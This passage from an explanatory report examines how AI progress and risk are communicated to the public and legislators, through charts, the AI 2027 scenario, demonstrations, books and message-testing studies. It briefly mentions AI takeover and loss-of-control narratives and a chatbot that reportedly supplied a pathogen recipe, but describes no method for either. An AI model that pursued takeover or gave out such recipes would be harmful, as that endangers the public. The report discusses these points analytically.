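| What followed | An interim report on what people had said, and a temporary expert group | A final plan six days after comments closed | A report that didn't show how comments had influenced it |

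None of the governments made it easy for a large and varied group to take part. The US asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia first mentioned its consultation on social media five days before the deadline. Its science ministry said the comments had improved the plan, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't point out any changes.

Australia did the most, holding roundtables and an online town hall and setting up the expert group after people had asked for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still concluded that none of the three governments was responsive, which seems harsh on Australia. A few hundred people who choose to comment are also a poor guide to what a country thinks, so a government may have good reason not to follow their advice.

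Aaronson and Moreno's first recommendation is to help people understand AI, so they don't think a lack of trust is the whole problem. But distrust can leave people less informed, because someone who expects officials to ignore their answers to a public consultation has little reason to study 52 questions about AI. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions given in such a consultation.

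## What have communicators tried, and what has been shown to work?

Governments that ask the public about AI will get more useful answers if people understand the subject. Communicators have tried charts, scenarios, demonstrations, props, essays, books and talks. Researchers have tested only a few of these, and they have mostly measured whether people became more worried.

Communication can make people more worried without making their beliefs more accurate, and neither more worry nor more accuracy guarantees a change in policy. Suppose a voter thinks AI gives no help with AI research, and after a talk she believes AI models become twice as capable every week. She is more worried, but her new belief is also badly wrong. She may still vote for the same candidate because she cares more about taxes.

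### Hours and prices

METR's time-horizon chart measures AI's ability in hours of human work, so a legislator who has never heard of SWE-bench can picture a task that takes a morning. But the hours don't show how often a model fails or how messy real work can be.

Prices are just as familiar. Suppose an AI agent charges $2 per attempt to fix a bug, half its attempts work, and checking each attempt takes $50 worth of someone's time. A working fix then costs $104. If a programmer would charge $200 for the fix, the agent's $2 price makes it look 100 times cheaper, when it is only about half the price. A cost per task is therefore informative only if it includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking.

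Even percentages can mislead people who follow AI closely. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The score doubles in both cases, but the first rise looks tiny on a chart.

### AI 2027

A story can show how one event leads to another, which a chart can't. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. During 2027 its models go from automating programming to superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which people slow AI down and one in which the race continues. The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again.

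The scenario helps people outside the industry see why automated AI research might affect them. But a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. If a story depends on ten events, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has an 11% chance of coming true.

The title caused confusion too. In November 2025 the authors added a note to explain that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their median dates were somewhat later. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 70% chance that AGI will come later or never.

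The AI 2027 scenario made dated predictions, so people can check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on one version of SWE-bench, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
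| An AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but almost half of those were about computing power. The organisation also admitted that a graph it had shared contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but slightly faster than a corrected version predicted.

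By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, rapid progress begins in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published, and ends that December. The same events would run from March 2027 to April 2028 at 90% of that pace, and from October 2027 to March 2029 at 70%.

The same update says the scenario's biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI. The authors thought AI had become a much more prominent issue, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They had also expected China's government to consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

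The authors graded their own predictions, but others have also been impressed. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress and thought the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of its predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Todd notes that the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

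Naam judges the scenario much less favourably, using data on real work. He finds that the scenario's task lengths at 80% success are 111 times as long as those AI can handle at the same success rate in OpenAI's everyday work. If task length doubles every four months, that gap represents more than two years of progress. The scenario can therefore look a few months or a few years late, depending on which tasks one uses to judge it.

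*AI 2027* has at least given its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, access to lawmakers. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, but that doesn't show that the scenario changed any senator's vote.

### A cloned voice and a box of test tubes

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a May 2023 hearing on AI by playing a recording in which software imitated his voice, reading words written by ChatGPT. Listeners didn't need to understand a benchmark to see that AI could imitate a politician, but the recording couldn't show how often such imitations fool voters.

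Demonstrations can also make AI look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model answers a difficult question correctly 30% of the time. A presenter who asks it the question ten times before the demonstration has a 97% chance of getting at least one correct answer to show. The audience would probably be less impressed if they saw all ten attempts.

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, used a physical prop to brief officials at the White House on AI and dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could potentially cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

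A box that size makes it easy to imagine one person causing a catastrophe, but it doesn't show how hard the laboratory work is or whether Casagrande could have found the same information without AI. Because he was an expert, it is also little evidence of what a beginner could do.

Casagrande acknowledged this gap in the evidence, but officials who remembered only the box would have missed it, though it was the most important uncertainty. In his *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), he told a Senate forum in December 2023 that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to measure how much AI could help someone misuse biology. Active Site's laboratory trial later found no significant overall benefit for beginners.

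### Essays by company leaders

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The comparison conveys well that a company could run a huge number of copies of a model at once, but it conveys uneven capabilities poorly, because people would expect geniuses to manage easy tasks that a model may still fail.

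Other essays are too vague to check. In a post quoted in *AI 2027*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" and a "glorious future". Without a date or a test for superintelligence, readers can't tell whether the company is on schedule.

Todd suggests a simple correction for the dates company leaders give. Someone who assumed that anything promised in six months would take between six and 18 would have done pretty well over the past 18 months. That record is a reason not to dismiss the leaders' essays as marketing, but it covers capabilities and doesn't make the leaders reliable about risks or regulation.

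In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made more checkable claims in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. A scorecard published two years later listed the essay's forecast that AI would do an AI researcher's job by 2027 as still open. It rated AI revenue as well behind the essay's sketch of about $100 billion a year. But OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that amount by July 2026, so the rating may depend on whether the count covers one company or several.

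### Books and films

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the conclusion of their 2025 book in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superhuman AI. The title is easy to remember and repeat, but it sounds certain about something that experts strongly disagree about, and it doesn't explain why the claim might be true.

Films can reach people who would never read a book about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list several that made the public pay more attention to an issue, including *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. They think an AI takeover is harder to make believable because nobody has experienced anything like it, while many viewers in 1983 remembered bombed cities. Stories such as *The Terminator* help people imagine losing control of AI, but they can leave the impression that the danger is a killer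 robot that a hero can defeat.

One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar worry that the wonderful stories in books on superintelligence make the subject easy to discuss, but the greatest risk may be somewhere else.

### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested the effect of a talk based on the book. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

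About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence in that answer and said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, they said how much they had already known about the arguments.

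| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Didn't change it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The people who knew the least beforehand changed their minds the most. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but only two experts lowered their estimates, so this could be chance.

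Most people in the study gave the same answer both times, and the average estimate rose only from about 51% to 57%. The study's most quotable result, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, makes the change sound bigger because the median moved from one range on the survey to the next.

The audience was also unusual. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend a talk on this risk may be easier to persuade than those who don't. The study had no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. No one surveyed them again a month later to see whether any change in their views had lasted.

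The survey can't show whether the talk made people's beliefs more accurate. When researchers put a similar question to AI experts in 2023, the median answer was 5%. The Harvard audience started far above that and moved further away. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether Soares or the typical expert is right. Asking people to explain one of Soares's arguments and the best objection to it could still have tested their understanding.

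### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debates catastrophic risks, quotes an editorial in *Nature* that called such warnings "fearmongering" and argued for more discussion of actual risks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

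The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People considered those harms more likely than a catastrophe whatever they had read.

One result did point towards distraction, but it was probably a fluke. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the third, which had more participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be due to chance.

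The critics may still be right about politicians and journalists. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased software, but a committee that spends its only AI hearing on extinction has no time left to discuss biased software. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed individuals right after they read the headlines, so their experiments don't show how institutions divide their time.

### Jobs, children and extinction

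Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, and think that messages about jobs and children will do this better than extinction warnings. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst. According to the paper's summary, this was true in every demographic group, but in its results extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

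This method ranks the 18 messages against each other but doesn't show whether any of them works. Even the lowest-ranked message might persuade people to call their senator. The test also didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the threat to their own job with political action. They often felt it was up to them to retrain.

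With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also skew a theme's score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real. People chose the other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

A successful campaign about jobs might not produce the policies that someone worried about biological weapons wants. Voters could get retraining schemes and rules for children's chatbots while AI companies went on testing their models as before. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will create demand for broader regulation, but their test can't show whether this would happen.

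### When new information changes little

Telling people that a danger is close may not change their views on policy. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 US adults. Some read that AI capable of transforming the economy would arrive as early as 2026, and others that it would not arrive until 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely affected support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income.

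The earlier dates also did little to change when participants expected job losses, so many may have doubted what they read. The result therefore doesn't prove that people would ignore a forecast they believed. Anyone repeating the experiment should separate the people who accepted the forecast from those who didn't.

AI experts can be just as hard to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked people with experience in machine learning to rate statements about AI risk before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. People who already know the arguments have less to learn from a short text, which fits the pattern at Harvard.

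Letting people try AI can change their political views without making them feel more at risk. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Using generative AI didn't increase their sense of risk. It made them more positive about the technology, but also more supportive of progressive social policies. The AI of 2024 was much less capable than today's, though, and a politician who watches an AI agent do his aide's job might react differently.

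A newer approach is to make distant risks feel personal. *The As-If Machine* (2026) studies stories that AI writes together with the participant. In its experiment on science funding, the story described a 14-month wait for a specialist caused by cuts to medical training grants. One comparison group read a standard story about a girl whose cancer scientists had cured, and another used the same AI to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. This design helps separate the effect of a personal story from that of any moving story or of writing with AI. However, people can come to feel that such a delay is close without learning how likely it is.

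None of these studies recruited legislators or tested whether people understood AI progress better afterwards. The best model for such a test may be the coronavirus experiment in which people worked out the growth in cases three days at a time, because the researchers could compare people's estimates with a correct answer.

A similar experiment on AI could show one group the time-horizon chart, give another the same facts in plain sentences, and let a third watch an agent attempt ten tasks. Researchers could then ask all three groups how often the agent would succeed at a new task and compare their answers with its actual success rate. Repeating the experiment with congressional aides would show whether the method that works best for the public also works for them.

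### The costs of a vivid warning

It can be right to raise an alarm that will probably turn out to be false. If a $1 billion precaution would prevent $100 billion of damage, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that damage is above 1%. Officials could therefore be right to act on 50 such warnings even if they expected 49 to be false alarms. But the public would see 49 apparent mistakes and might ignore the one warning that was correct.

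Dated forecasts create a similar problem. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can automate programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they inferred a speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

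Good forecasters change their minds when they get new evidence, but a newspaper reader who sees several different dates in a year may conclude that nobody knows anything. If 2027 passes uneventfully, many people will say that *AI 2027* was wrong. Its authors could once have answered that they had always thought a later date more likely, but that answer will be much less convincing after November's forecast. They have reduced the damage somewhat by publishing probabilities and grading their own predictions, though most people who remember the title will not read the grades.

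Warnings can also draw attention to a dangerous use of AI. Casagrande showed his test tubes at a private briefing, but the press later reported that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The story could give someone the idea of asking a chatbot for such help. Communicators can lower this risk by showing the details only to officials and telling the public what the evidence means, but the public then has to trust them.

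### Rewriting a technical finding

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is a useful test for a writer because it is important, uncertain and easy to misquote. Here is a technical summary:

Since October 2025, Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty). METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

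Summarizing this as "AI is now twice as smart and does 80% of the work of building itself" would confuse the pace of improvement with ability, and a share of the speed-up with a share of the work.

The first step is to find a unit that readers know. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the index had been rising by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29. Few readers know what a point means, so the article also explains that the models now gain in one year what used to take almost two. The comparison in years is much clearer, but readers still need a reminder that the gain is on a particular set of tests.

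The ranges are harder to simplify because each one measures something different. A lay reader doesn't need all three, but needs to know that the true figure could be much lower or higher than two. "Anywhere from slightly faster to about three times as fast" covers all of them without suggesting more precision than METR had.

The 80% figure is best left out, because METR called it a guess and explaining it takes more arithmetic than most readers will want. Lifland and colleagues, for example, convert it into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is roughly the doubled pace divided by the 1.2-fold pace expected without AI. "Most of the speed-up" is enough, as long as the reader knows it is a guess.

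The finished version might read:

> Anthropic's AI models are probably improving about twice as fast as they were before October 2025, according to METR, an outside group that spent 11 weeks studying the company. The true pace could be anywhere from slightly faster than before to about three times as fast. Most of the tests METR used have clear goals and checkable answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR guesses that most of the speed-up now comes from Anthropic using AI in its own research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public report.

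A writer with room for one sentence could say, "Anthropic's AI seems to be improving about twice as fast as before, probably with AI's help, but much of the evidence is secret."
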